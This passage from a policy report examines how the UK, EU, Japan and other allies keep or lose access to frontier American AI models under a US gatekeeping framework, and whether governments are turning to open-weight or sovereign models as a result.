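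Narayan was more cautious about how long the arrangement would last. He said that anyone who relies on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). AISI still needs each developer's consent, and the White House could make the same request again. Outsiders may not notice if it does, because the British government does not give a "running commentary" on the models being tested, as Narayan told Parliament in a written answer in January (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Neither Stan nor Butcher reports whether AISI has since received Mythos 5.1.

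Permission to test a model also doesn't let British hospitals or banks use it to repair their own systems.

| Kind of access | Who has to agree | Position of allies after October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | The developer, which US officials can ask to wait | Restored for the UK, according to its minister |
| Early use as a trusted partner | The developer and the US government | No foreign partner named in reports through mid-October |
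| Use after general release | The developer, unless BIS requires a license | Available, as with Fable 5 since July 1 |

### What other allies have said and done

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them, a legal power that Britain lacks. The terms of this power are public, which RUSI contrasts with the classified threshold in Trump's order. But developers are reluctant to give the AI Office early access because it is also their regulator, and its powers would be of little use if a developer kept a model out of Europe.

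The EU has said little publicly about the American framework and declined to comment when Axios asked in August. European leaders met Trump and the heads of AI companies at the G7 summit in France in June, while Fable 5 was offline, but according to RUSI they did not discuss the order that had caused the shutdown.

Japan's position is less clear. Its companies lost access to Fable 5 in June like everyone else's, but Axios, Stan and Butcher mention neither a Japanese response to the framework nor a Japanese request for early access.

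AISI announced a deeper partnership with its Australian counterpart in May and a joint statement with Germany on AI safety on June 30. These agreements between allies can spread testing expertise, but they can't give allies access to an American model that its developer has withheld. At the United Nations in September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue common safety standards, Butcher reports. Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves, so an agreement on shared access seems unlikely soon.

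### Whether allies are turning to other models

RUSI argues that American gatekeeping will encourage other countries to build their own models or rely more on open-weight ones, many of them Chinese. A ministry that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it whatever Washington decides, while users of Fable 5 lost access within hours.

The evidence that it has already happened is weak. RUSI's June essay cites the European Commission's Technological Sovereignty Package, which includes a proposed law to expand Europe's AI infrastructure, and a plan by BAE Systems, Thales UK and others for a "fully sovereign" British model. A package of that size takes months to prepare, so a shutdown on June 12 can't have been the original reason for it, although the shutdown may have increased support for it.

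The examples of open models have the same problem. Singapore's national AI program was building on Alibaba's Qwen, which RUSI describes as the most downloaded model family on the website Hugging Face. Chile's president had announced Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, in February. These examples show that demand for alternatives was already strong. Low cost, local languages and the freedom to modify a model could explain much of that demand, even if no one feared losing access to American models.

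Better evidence would be a government or company that replaced an American model after June and cited uncertain access, or a change in adoption figures by country. RUSI offers neither. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (August 2026) shows that the shutdown has at least affected the British debate. It argues that Washington's ability to withdraw models should change how Britain thinks about using them in critical infrastructure, but also that sovereign control is a complex problem. The British government's behavior suggests that it still wants American models for now, since it lobbied to get its access back.

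Open models are also poorly suited to the trusted-partner program's purpose. A bank wants the strongest available model to find flaws in its software before attackers do, and RUSI accepts that closed models kept an advantage in the most difficult hacking tasks, even as open ones narrowed the gap. Where an open model is good enough, users can choose an American one over a Chinese one, because the framework reportedly doesn't restrict American open models either.

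Building a national model would not end the dependence on Washington either. A European developer would probably train the model on Nvidia chips, which it can buy without a license only as long as Washington allows. No American official could switch off the finished model, but the developer would need more chips to train the next one.
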